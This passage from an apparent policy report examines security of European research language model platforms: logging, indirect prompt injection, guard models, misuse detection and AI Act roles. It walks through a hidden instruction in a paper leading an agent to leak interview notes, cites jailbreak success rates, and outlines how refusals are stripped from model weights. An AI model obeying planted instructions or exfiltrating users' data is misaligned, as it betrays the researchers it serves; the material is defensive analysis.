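Regulation 2018/1725 and the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer needs a recognised safeguard, such as a Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. The EDPS stresses that an institution is also responsible for transfers that its processors make on its behalf. According to the European Ombudsman, Microsoft and Amazon process GPT@EC's data in European data centres, but transfers abroad might occur with models on Microsoft's cloud.

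Keeping data in Europe does not by itself protect it from foreign governments. Some countries can require AI companies to hand over users' data for national security or law enforcement, as Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* notes. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are in the EU. EU law limits when the provider may comply, so the provider may have to break one law or the other.

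The European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on work devices in February 2026. It did so after its IT department concluded that it could not guarantee the safety of some of them, including writing assistants, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026).

What a provider stores matters more than where. A company that deletes each prompt after answering has no old prompts to hand over, although a government might order it to start keeping new ones. Encrypting stored files with a key that only the customer holds also helps protect them, but without hardware protection the provider could still read the text while the model processes it.

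Foreign control can also cut users off from a service. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, then later lifted the restriction. Hosting the models in a European data centre would not have kept them available to the affected users.

An open-weight model is much less exposed to this, wherever it comes from. Once Masaryk University has downloaded the Chinese model Kimi K3, the university can run it in Czechia without sending anything to the developer, who cannot switch it off. A model's origin may still be a reason to worry about its answers or hidden behaviour.

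The European Commission says it awarded a tender in April 2026 that lets EU institutions buy up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services over six years. It is not publicly clear whether any of GPT@EC's models will move to these services. Even an operator that uses only its own machines must obey European courts and police, who can demand any logs it has kept.

### How much to log

An operator that suspects abuse wants to know what the user asked, while the sociologist would prefer that nobody could ever find out. Each way of keeping logs gives up something:

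| What the operator keeps | What it can investigate | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| No content, only account, time, model and token counts | Stolen keys and unusual volume | Proof of what a user wrote |
| All content for a short time | Any incident reported quickly | Incidents reported late; an intruder can read recent prompts |
| Content under codes instead of users' names | Patterns in one user's requests | Quick identification; the text may still name people |
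| Content only after an alert | Requests that a detector flagged | Everything the detector missed |

Suppose the police find one of the platform's API keys, last used at the start of March, on a fraudster's laptop in mid-April. An operator with no content logs can see that the key sent 4,000 short requests in one night. That is enough to block the key and warn its owner, but not to prove that the requests produced fraudulent emails. An operator that keeps everything for 30 days has the same problem, because it has already deleted the text.

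The archive would also have put everyone else at risk. If 2,000 users each send 20 prompts a day, the service accumulates 1.2 million prompts in 30 days and 14.6 million in a year, and an intruder could copy them all in a single breach. Short retention also makes people's legal rights easier to honour. The EDPS gives the example of an institution that receives a request for old chatbot conversations and can truthfully answer that it keeps nothing beyond 30 days.

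The gateway can pseudonymise the logs by replacing each username with a code computed with a secret key. Analysts can then see that one person sent 300 similar prompts, but to identify that person they must ask a colleague who holds the key. If the operator changes the key every month, nobody can follow a user for longer than that, but this also hides abuse spread over several months. The logs remain personal data for an operator that can reverse the codes. Replacing usernames also doesn't protect the interviewees whose names appear in the text.

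Some details can be left out of logs without much loss. The survey software in *PANEL* converts each IP address to a country code and never stores the address. On a language model platform, country codes would still reveal when a key is suddenly used from another country, but not when a thief uses it from the owner's country. The software also records every data export, so an administrator cannot secretly copy the archive. Recording exports would be useful for prompt logs too.

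Keeping content only after an alert shrinks the archive more than any other option except keeping none. Suppose 10 of the platform's 40,000 daily prompts are abusive, and the detector catches 8 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. The operator then saves about 408 prompts a day, about 1% of the total, but about 400 of them are not abusive. Toxicologists and scholars of extremism will appear in the archive far more often than historians of architecture, and their prompts may be among the most confidential on the platform. The operator also keeps no text from the two abusive prompts the detector misses each day.

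An alert can come late in a conversation, after the messages that explain it. The operator could keep each conversation in temporary memory for, say, an hour and save it only if an alert follows. The operator should tell users about this temporary copy, because "we do not store prompts" would no longer be quite accurate.

For a research platform, a sensible compromise would be to keep records without content for six months to a year, roughly as GPT@EC does with its login and security records, and to save text only after an alert. The operator could encrypt the flagged text, require two people to open it and delete it after 30 days unless an investigation has begun. The operator would sometimes be unable to prove who wrote a fraudulent email, but that seems acceptable if it avoids holding millions of unpublished research prompts, especially since a fraudster can run a smaller open-weight model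 at home with no logs. In a federation, every site would have to follow the same rule, because a site that kept full logs would store the text of each request it received.

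## Attacks hidden in documents and tools

The sociologist's transcript can leave the platform through the model's output, even if nobody breaks into a server or reads a log. A model that only answers questions can mislead her but cannot send her data anywhere. The risk grows when a platform connects the model to document searches, code or other services, because software then acts on the text the model writes.

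### From answering to acting

Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant passages using a separate model that turns each passage in the collection into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each list has 2,560 numbers in CERIT-SC's *AI Coding Assistants Integration*, which explains how to make program code searchable this way. When the sociologist asks how her interviewees describe night shifts, the software converts her question into the same kind of list, finds the passages with the most similar lists and copies them into the prompt. The language model then answers from one long text containing the platform's instructions, her question and the passages.

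An agent repeats a similar cycle many times. LUMI's *Local agents, remote brains* describes a coding agent that runs on the researcher's computer and uses a model on the supercomputer. The agent program sends the model her request with a hidden list of available tools. The model replies with a command, for example to search all files for a word. The program runs the command and returns the result, and the cycle continues until the task is finished. The model only produces text, so the harm it can do depends on the permissions of the program that runs its commands.

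### Why models confuse data with instructions

CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, compares prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a vulnerable website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database runs part of the input as if the programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately. Language models have no equivalent because, as the security consultancy NCC Group explains in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, nothing in their architecture separates instructions from other text. An operator can add a note that the next passage is only data, but the note is also just text, and the model usually, but not always, follows it.

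Security specialists call attacks through such outside material *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction does not come from the user. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described it as an intrinsic vulnerability in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). Two years later, CERT-EU's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* reported that attackers were already using it, that existing defences were not effective against it, and that it had no obvious permanent fix. Microsoft (2025) combines several partial defences, including tools that try to detect attacks and Spotlighting, a technique that sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt.

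### How private notes could leave

Suppose the sociologist's research assistant is an agent that can search her interview notes and open web pages. A colleague shares a paper by an author neither of them knows, and she asks the assistant to compare it with her own findings. The paper contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, to find her notes about one interviewee and include them in a request to a certain website. The assistant follows the instruction and also gives her an ordinary comparison. The website's owner can then read the notes in the server's records.

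Mittal and Fraunholz (2025), who tested indirect prompt injection on a range of models, warn that tools and retrieval make models both more useful and easier to abuse. The attack on the sociologist needs every step to work, so a defence at any one of them could stop it:

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The paper enters the collection | A scan for hidden text |
| The model reads the instruction | Marking the paper as untrusted; an attack detector |
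| The assistant searches the notes | No access to notes while it works on a stranger's paper |
| The assistant prepares the web request | Asking the sociologist, and showing her the full address |
| The request leaves the network | A firewall that allows only approved sites |

Scanning, marking and detection help only if they catch this instruction or lead the model to ignore it. Blocking access to the notes or to the website works even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

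### What research platforms already connect

Neurodesk offers several coding agents besides the FedLLM one in its notebooks. Its guide, *Scientific Agents*, tells users of one notebook agent to "select all tools" before giving it a task, and users of another agent, Claude Code, to approve permission requests as it works. The guide does not mention FedLLM, whose agent may have different settings.

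CERIT-SC's sample configuration for Claude Code uses the "acceptEdits" mode, which lets the agent change files without asking each time. Its example for another agent, Codex, uses the "--full-auto" option. These settings help people get started, and users can change them, but many will probably keep the ones they copied from the guide.

The operator runs the model, while agents like these run in a notebook or on a laptop. The operator's gateway handles the prompts but doesn't control what the agent does with the answers. Even if EGI secured every server in FedLLM, a researcher could still lose her notes through an agent with too many permissions. Whoever sets up the notebook therefore has to provide much of the protection.

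FedLLM also supports the search for datasets and applications in EOSC Data Commons, a project that helps people find and reuse data from national repositories. Sipos and colleagues explain that its search tool uses language models to rank results and summarise why they are relevant. The dataset descriptions come from many outside repositories, so an attacker could try to hide an instruction in one to raise a dataset's ranking. A second tool copies the chosen dataset and application to the user's computing environment and runs them, so a manipulated ranking could do more harm than it would in a tool that only searches.

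On AI4EOSC, users with their own model can build agents, attach document collections and set their own input and output filters. This gives research groups flexibility, but few of them are trained to make the security decisions involved. AI4EOSC has also announced a catalogue of research agents.

### How often attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Attacks hidden in outside data worked better than those that came directly from the user. The low average understates the risk because an attacker can try again. On a subset of the attacks, one attempt was enough to produce 20 to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attempts were enough to produce nearly 100% of them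 for most models.

A later competition covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, so the ranking is out of date, but the difference shows that the choice of model affects how often attacks succeed.

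Even the lower success rate of 0.5% is a problem if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each of 100 manipulated papers had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 39%. At 8.5% each, at least one would almost certainly work. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. It is not publicly known how well the models on FedLLM or AI4EOSC would resist these attacks.

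### What defences cost

A defence that blocks every action would stop all attacks but make the agent useless. *ActGuard* (2026) therefore measures how many tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, how many it completes during an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

*AutoDojo* (2026) shows that a filter can stop an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. In its tests on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When *AutoDojo* generated new attacks, 8.2% of them succeeded despite the filter, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had achieved without it. An operator who tests a filter only against known attacks could easily overestimate how well it works.

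Users can reduce the risk by giving precise instructions. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the most to the agent and 13.9% when they specified the task fully. Asking the assistant to compare one table with one set of notes is therefore probably safer than asking it to do whatever the paper requires.

Filters are also hard to design because some outside instructions are legitimate. A neuroscientist's coding agent, for example, may have to follow a stranger's installation guide to set up a program. *ActGuard* uses a test with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attacks. The test includes legitimate outside instructions, so a defence that removes every outside instruction loses points for unfinished work.

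*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) limits an agent to the actions that its current task permits. No attack succeeded in its tests, even when the attackers adapted to the defence, but the researchers supplied an ideal policy for each task. Someone can write such a policy for a bank transfer, which needs one recipient and one amount. It is much harder to write one when a user asks the agent to find out why an analysis keeps crashing, because nobody knows in advance which files the agent will need.

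### The German and French principles

In August 2025, BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI published joint principles based on *zero trust*, an approach in which no user, device or program gets access just because it is inside the network. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the main advice as giving these systems only the access they need, making their decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. A catalogue entry of the same name from Universidad de los Andes lists the six principles as authentication and authorisation, restrictions on inputs and outputs, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness.

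Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, presents the principles on behalf of BSI, warns against blind trust in a model's output, and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. The agencies' document states that "residual risks may remain" even if an operator follows all of it, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025).

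The principles do not prescribe particular technologies. ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) is more specific, and several of its recommendations apply directly to the sociologist's assistant.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

An attacker can steal the sociologist's notes only if the model has access to private data, reads text from an outsider and has a way to send data out. cusy's *‘LLM Agents and Security’ in Linux Magazin 01/2026* recommends dividing work so that each subtask lacks at least one of these. She could have the paper summarised in a session without access to her notes, then compare the summary with her notes in a second session without web access. The second session needs this restriction because the summary may repeat the hidden instruction.

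NCC Group suggests limiting a model's tools according to the data it has read. For example, an assistant could lose web access as soon as it opens a stranger's document. The operator can also offer agents with a fixed set of tools, as EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite organisation, does on its internal service. Having fewer tools limits what an intruder can reach if the gateway's tool connection has a flaw, as LiteLLM's did.

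During retrieval, the software should search only the documents the user has permission to open. ANSSI points out that this is possible for documents added at the time of the question but not for data used to train the model. The software must check permissions before passages enter the prompt, because if the model receives everyone's notes and an instruction to keep some of them secret, a prompt injection may override that instruction. Permission checks would prevent the manipulated paper from exposing another team's interviews, but they wouldn't protect the sociologist's own notes, which she is allowed to read.

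LUMI recommends running coding agents in a container, because an agent that misinterprets a request could delete files on the researcher's computer. ANSSI is stricter and advises against automatically running AI-generated code in the development environment at all. Few researchers would accept that rule for a coding agent, since much of its value comes from running code and correcting the errors. A container holding only a copy of the current project is a reasonable compromise, though it protects only the rest of the computer and not the data inside the container. Neurodesk's *Opencode*, for example, has users store their API key in the agent's configuration file, where an agent manipulated by an attacker might be able to read it.

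Restricting outgoing connections would have stopped the theft at its last step. ANSSI wants operators to document, approve and filter all network traffic between an AI system and other resources. A coding agent may need to reach the model's gateway and a package index, but it rarely needs an unknown website. Attackers can still send stolen data through an approved site where anyone can publish text, as TeamPCP's use of GitHub showed. The chat page should also not automatically load images from unknown addresses, because the request would come from the user's browser and bypass the server's firewall.

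### Human checkpoints and audit trails

ANSSI recommends that AI systems never automatically carry out critical actions such as making payments, publishing content or creating privileged accounts. It also advises operators to limit or prohibit automatic actions when the system handles uncontrolled inputs such as emails or web pages. Even opening a web page can do harm that cannot be undone if it sends the sociologist's notes to a stranger's server.

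Asking the user to confirm an action works only if she can judge what she is approving. "Allow web access?" gives her very little information, while showing the full address and the data to be sent might reveal an attempted data theft. An agent that asks at each of 50 steps will also train her to click "yes". Confirmation is therefore best kept for actions that send data out or that she cannot undo.

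According to Sipos and colleagues, deciding where to place such checkpoints becomes a critical challenge as research agents grow more autonomous. Another challenge they list is that small errors accumulate. If each step is correct 99% of the time, an agent completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. A hidden instruction can do more damage than a random error, because it can steer every later step towards the attacker's goal. Reproducibility is also a problem, because models change often and may answer the same prompt differently. EGI plans to work on these problems and on auditing tools in future projects.

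Auditing agents conflicts with keeping few logs. ANSSI recommends recording users' queries, the data added to them, tool calls and answers, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. FedLLM promises not to retain user data. A compromise would be to record which tool the agent used, which document it opened and which website it contacted, but not the contents of either. The log should contain only the site's name, because the full web address could include the stolen notes. If the agent runs in a notebook, the notebook's operator has to keep this record, since the web request may never pass through the model's gateway.

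## Detecting and stopping misuse

The stranger who steals the sociologist's notes through a manipulated paper needs no account on the platform. Other people do harm through an account of their own, or one they have stolen or bought. *Misuse* here means using the service to harm others, or reselling access to it. The main kinds look very different to an operator:

| Misuse | What the operator might see |
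|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Long automated sessions that look for flaws in software, much like a security test |
| Fraud | Ordinary letters and messages in unusual numbers |
| Abusive images | Requests for sexual images of children or real people, if the platform offers an image model |
| Dangerous biology or chemistry | One or two technical questions, similar to a toxicologist's |
| Mass propaganda | Hundreds of versions of the same political comment |
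| Resale of access | Unrelated requests in many languages from one account, day and night |

An operator needs several checks because misuse takes different forms that one check cannot handle. A single answer about a pathogen could do serious harm, so the operator has to block it before the user reads it. A fraudulent email may read like one from a real bank and look suspicious only alongside thousands of others.

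### Recent evidence

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attackers combine automated hacking programs that security testers originally developed with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Both are relevant to public platforms, which run open-weight models and hand out free API keys that somebody could resell.

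Artex is the program that currently gets the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This incident was separate from the theft of the Commission's cloud key in March. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the attacks exploit only known weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. The programs also generate a lot of detectable activity on a victim's network, although future versions may be stealthier.

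The attackers need little skill. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Loui said that the safeguards of older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are easy to overcome, and that an attacker can always start a new session and try again.

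University membership is a poor filter for such people. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, reports that the operations the AI company Anthropic disrupted included an exploit "foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Others don't need their own account because they can use stolen keys. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes a hacking tool that runs on such keys and is for sale on criminal forums.

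An operator should treat misuse as likely, but cannot yet estimate how often it happens on a service like its own, because neither Johnson nor Martin names a public research platform as the source of the models or keys.

### What the model refuses

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests. This costs the operator nothing, and the model can take the whole conversation into account. But it has no information about who is asking or what the same person tried in another session.

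Refusals also work less well in some languages than in others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, put 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages to several models. The table shows how often two sizes of Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful answer:

| Language | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
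|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| German | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Czech | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Slovenian | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 5.6% |

The larger model performed much more evenly across languages, so a platform that offers a small model to save GPU time may lose more protection in Latvian than in German. Two guard models judged the answers, and a third model decided when they disagreed. If these models make more mistakes in Latvian than in English, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

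Developers can close much of the gap by training models to refuse in each language. The researchers took versions of the models whose refusals had been removed and trained them to refuse again. After training in English only, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests. Training with fewer than 3,000 examples in each of the 12 languages reduced this to 1.5%.

Anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its refusals fairly easily. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the difference associated with refusing and remove it. The stripped version of the small Llama gave harmful answers to 75% of the English requests. Users who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot do this, so they have to trick the model instead. The operator should check that the model it downloaded is not a stripped copy, since people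 publish these on the same sites as the originals.

### How well guard models work

If a guard model rejects a prompt, the platform saves the GPU time an answer would have taken. Checking the answer also catches harmful text that a harmless-looking prompt produced, but the user must either wait for the check or risk seeing the answer disappear halfway through. The guard needs its own computing power in either case.

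Guards differ greatly in how many unsafe prompts they catch. *SingGuard* (2026) compared several on two multilingual collections of prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the unsafe prompts in one collection and 29% in the other, while a newer guard, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, caught 87% and 77%. An operator that installed Llama Guard 3 two years ago and still uses it may be missing many unsafe prompts.

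Guard models also differ in how many harmless texts they flag. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its own multilingual guard flagged 9.8% of the harmless items in one test. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B scored at most one point higher out of 100 on overall harm detection but flagged more than twice as many harmless items.

A guard for a single language can flag far fewer harmless prompts by mistake. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard trained on 6,885 Polish texts rated by more than 1,500 volunteers. It flagged 0.63% of real users' harmless prompts, compared with 4.70% for an earlier Polish guard of the same size and 16 to 17% for multilingual guards.

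The first version of Bielik Guard flagged too much text about crime, so the developers corrected its threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. This cut false alarms from 1.20% to 0.63%, but it also reduced the share of toxic prompts the guard caught from 70% to 56% on a separate set of 520, nearly all about crime. When the developers made small changes to accents, capitals, letters and spacing in their main test, the share of harmful content that the guard recognised fell from 81% to 62%. The guard covers only five categories, which include crime and self-harm but not attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

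There is less evidence for other European languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests a guard that checks answers in 17 languages. Its score, out of 100, combines how much harm the guard catches with how often its alarms are right. The guard scored 87.1 in English and 85.5 across ten other European languages. The gap is small, but the test leaves out at least 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

Most of these figures come from developers testing their own guards, and the test collections also contain errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found that an English benchmark systematically labels harmless content as harmful, so a guard that correctly allows this content is scored as if it had missed harmful content.

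Averages also hide how a guard treats doctors who ask about lethal doses or security researchers who ask how an exploit works. Guards probably flag these users' questions far more often than other people's. Before switching a guard on, an operator could ask such users for a few hundred of their ordinary questions and count how many the guard blocks.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good filter raises mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a platform receives 1 million requests a day, 100 of them abusive, and its filter catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter would raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so only about 0.9% of the alarms would be real.

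Bielik Guard's alarms would be correct far less often on the platform in the example than its published figure suggests. On the real Polish prompts, 78% of its alarms were correct. Together with its false alarm rate, this implies that more than 2% of those prompts were harmful. On the platform, only 0.01% are, so the guard would raise about 6,300 false alarms a day and at most 100 correct ones.

A second check can reduce false alarms, and because it examines only flagged requests, it can be slower and more expensive than the first. If it has the same error rates as the first filter and its mistakes are unrelated, it confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms and only 100 of the 10,000 false ones. But two filters trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same texts. If the second repeats 20% of the first one's false alarms, 2,000 remain.

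Counting flags per account can help more than judging each request separately. Suppose the platform has 50,000 active users who each send 20 requests a day, and five of them send all the abusive requests. The operator investigates an account only if it receives at least four flags in a day. The five abusers would receive about 18 flags each and would almost certainly reach that threshold. If false alarms are random, about two of the other 49,995 users would also reach it.

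| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90 requests | 9,999 requests | 0.9% |
| Second check, unrelated mistakes | 81 requests | 100 requests | 45% |
| Second check, repeats 20% of false alarms | 81 requests | 2,000 requests | 4% |
| At least four flags per account | 5 accounts | 2 accounts | 70% |

The result in the last row depends heavily on false alarms being random, which they are not on a research platform. Suppose 500 of the users study poisons, malware or extremism, and the filter flags 20% of their requests. On an average day, nearly 300 of them would get four flags. The five abusers would then make up less than 2% of the accounts under investigation, hardly better than with the filter alone, and the operator would be investigating the same researchers week after week. It could exempt researchers whose work it has already checked,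 but it would have to decide who deserves an exemption.

### What patterns can add

Besides flags, an operator can look for patterns such as thousands of nearly identical prompts or a sudden change of language and subject. These patterns are the main evidence of resale and mass fraud, where each request may look innocent to a guard. Counting by account also defeats the trick Loui described, because a new session doesn't reset the count.

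Monitoring usage patterns does not catch somebody who asks one dangerous question, or who spreads the work over 20 accounts and stays below every limit. It also flags some honest work as abuse, because a linguist who generates 5,000 variants of a sentence produces much the same usage pattern as a propagandist.

To count anything by user, the operator has to link requests to accounts. It doesn't need to keep the text, because the gateway can store the number of flags and delete the prompt. In a federation such as FedLLM, the count belongs in the central gateway, because a single site would see only some of a user's requests and might not be able to tell different users' requests apart.

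### Human review and suspension

A human reviewer can consider information that a filter cannot, such as the user's field and publications, or ask the user what the project is about. But reviewers are too expensive to use on every alarm. At two minutes each, the 10,089 daily alarms from the filter alone would take 336 hours to review, or 42 people working eight hours each. Reviewing seven accounts for half an hour each would take one person a morning.

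When more than 99 in every 100 alarms are false, reviewers are also likely to start dismissing alarms without reading the prompts carefully. Some cases need expertise that a platform's engineers lack. For example, a question about how a nerve agent affects the body may come from somebody developing an antidote, and the prompt may be in Latvian. The operator could send such cases to a specialist at another institution, but then one more person would read unpublished research. Reviewers can see only the text that the operator logs.

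Suspension has to cover the account's API keys too, and even then the abuser may return with another account. It can also affect innocent users. Even in the favourable version of the example, two innocent accounts a day add up to more than 700 a year. Other suspended accounts belong to people whose keys were stolen. An operator can often start with a milder measure, such as blocking one key or pausing access to one model, and reserve immediate suspension for cases where waiting could cause serious harm.

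The operator should then tell the user the reason and let them appeal to someone who did not make the decision. A doctoral student with a deadline, for example, needs an answer within days. The operator could also count how many appeals succeed, since this is one of the few ways to find out how often its filters and reviewers are wrong.

Under the European Commission's policy for the EOSC EU Node, any violation may lead to suspension or termination, and the enforcement clause mentions no appeal. After a termination, the Node immediately ends the user's access and deletes the user's data or separates them from the account, except where the law requires it to keep them. The user also loses any remaining credits. A user who later proved their innocence might get the account back but not the work. A language model service that stores conversations or document collections should freeze them until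 the time for an appeal has passed.

### Choosing a model as a safeguard

An operator also controls misuse by choosing which models to offer. If a model cannot write a working exploit, it doesn't matter whether somebody tricks it into trying.

The Chinese company Moonshot applied this idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the Kimi K3 model that FedLLM offers. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a product launch. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

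| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more training of the kind that improves coding and other practical tasks. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, while the rest of that training had raised it by 57. Programming skill evidently carries over to hacking, so removing the obvious material has a limited effect.

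The released model remains highly capable at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated computer networks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that it performed comparably to one of Anthropic's most capable models from June, a level no open-weight model had reached before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

An operator that replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro would offer its users a model that solves more than twice as many exploit tasks, even though the developer took more care with it. The operator might still upgrade, because researchers want the better programming skills and criminals can get the weights anyway. But a free service would spare criminals the cost of the hardware. The operator could keep K3 as the general model, or offer K3.1 Pro first to users it knows well.

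Operators often have little information for this choice. The research company SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety test results for only 31 of them (3.6%), nine of which had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have run tests they did not publish. AI4EOSC and FedLLM both offer Chinese models, so they would have to test these themselves or rely on bodies such as AISI.

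Safety problems are not limited to Chinese models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. A platform that runs its own models to protect users' data has to choose from open-weight models, so it may need stronger checks around the model than a platform that relays requests to a commercial provider that monitors for abuse itself.

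### What the European platforms publish

EGI's guide to FedLLM mentions no content filter and contains no rules on acceptable use or procedure for suspected abuse, though EGI's general terms do apply. EGI promises not to retain user data, which would make it hard to review a suspicious request afterwards unless FedLLM makes an exception for alerts.

AI4EOSC has a clearer acceptable use policy, but it is not publicly clear whether its shared models have a filter. Where groups set filters for their own models, strictness may vary between groups. AI-on-Demand bans bypassing safeguards but doesn't specify what the safeguards are.

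Neither these operators nor the Commission, which has a scanner for GPT@EC, appears to publish how often its checks raise false alarms, how many accounts it suspends or how many suspensions it reverses. A malware researcher choosing between the platforms would have to ask each operator whether her normal work could get her account suspended.

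## Duties under the AI Act and EU cybersecurity law

Under EU law, the security duties of an operator of a public language model service depend on what it offers and what kind of organisation it is. There is no single set of security rules for these services.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, assigns duties by role. The *provider* of a model develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The provider of an AI system does the same with a finished application, such as a chatbot, or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. The full definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act.

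### Which role an operator has

An operator that hosts an unchanged open-weight model is normally not the model's provider. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidance on general-purpose models that a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. The same reasoning should apply when a computing centre downloads the model and runs it. Moonshot, not Masaryk University, therefore has to adopt a copyright policy for Kimi K3 and publish a summary of its training data.

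An operator that offers only an API is probably not the provider of an AI system either, since a model is only a component of one. This is less certain when the gateway adds hidden instructions and filters, because the service then resembles a finished application.

Some developers exclude the EU in their licences, as Tencent has done for several of its Hunyuan models. If a company builds such a model into a system and offers that system in the EU, the Commission treats the company as the model's provider. An operator that added such a model to its chatbot might therefore have to summarise the model's training data without having seen it.

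Fine-tuning makes an operator the provider of the modified model only if it changes the model significantly. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so an operator would have to train it on roughly another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A research group that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own papers uses one 50,000th of that amount. Even above the threshold, the operator's documentation only has to cover the modification.

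The Commission's computing threshold works less well for safety, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing but may greatly increase the harm it can do. The Commission calls the threshold "indicative", so an operator that published a model modified this way could not rely on the threshold alone.

An operator that offers a chatbot under its own name is the provider of an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a public authority that develops a chatbot for its own use, and GPT@EC fits this example well. Free services are not exempt, because "putting into service", unlike "placing on the market", does not require a commercial activity.

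The chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as it usually is on a page where researchers log in to chat with a model. If an agent emails an interviewee to arrange a meeting, its provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The provider must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, with an exception for routine editing help.

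The deployer is usually the user's employer. When the sociologist uses the chatbot for her work, her university is the deployer and she is not. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers and deployers must also help their staff learn about AI.

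A marketplace that only lists other firms' models is not their provider. If it supplies finished AI systems commercially, it may be a *distributor*, but the Act requires distributors to check only high-risk systems. If AI-on-Demand ran one of the listed models as a chatbot under its own name, it would become the chatbot's provider, regardless of what its terms require of users.

### When the duties apply

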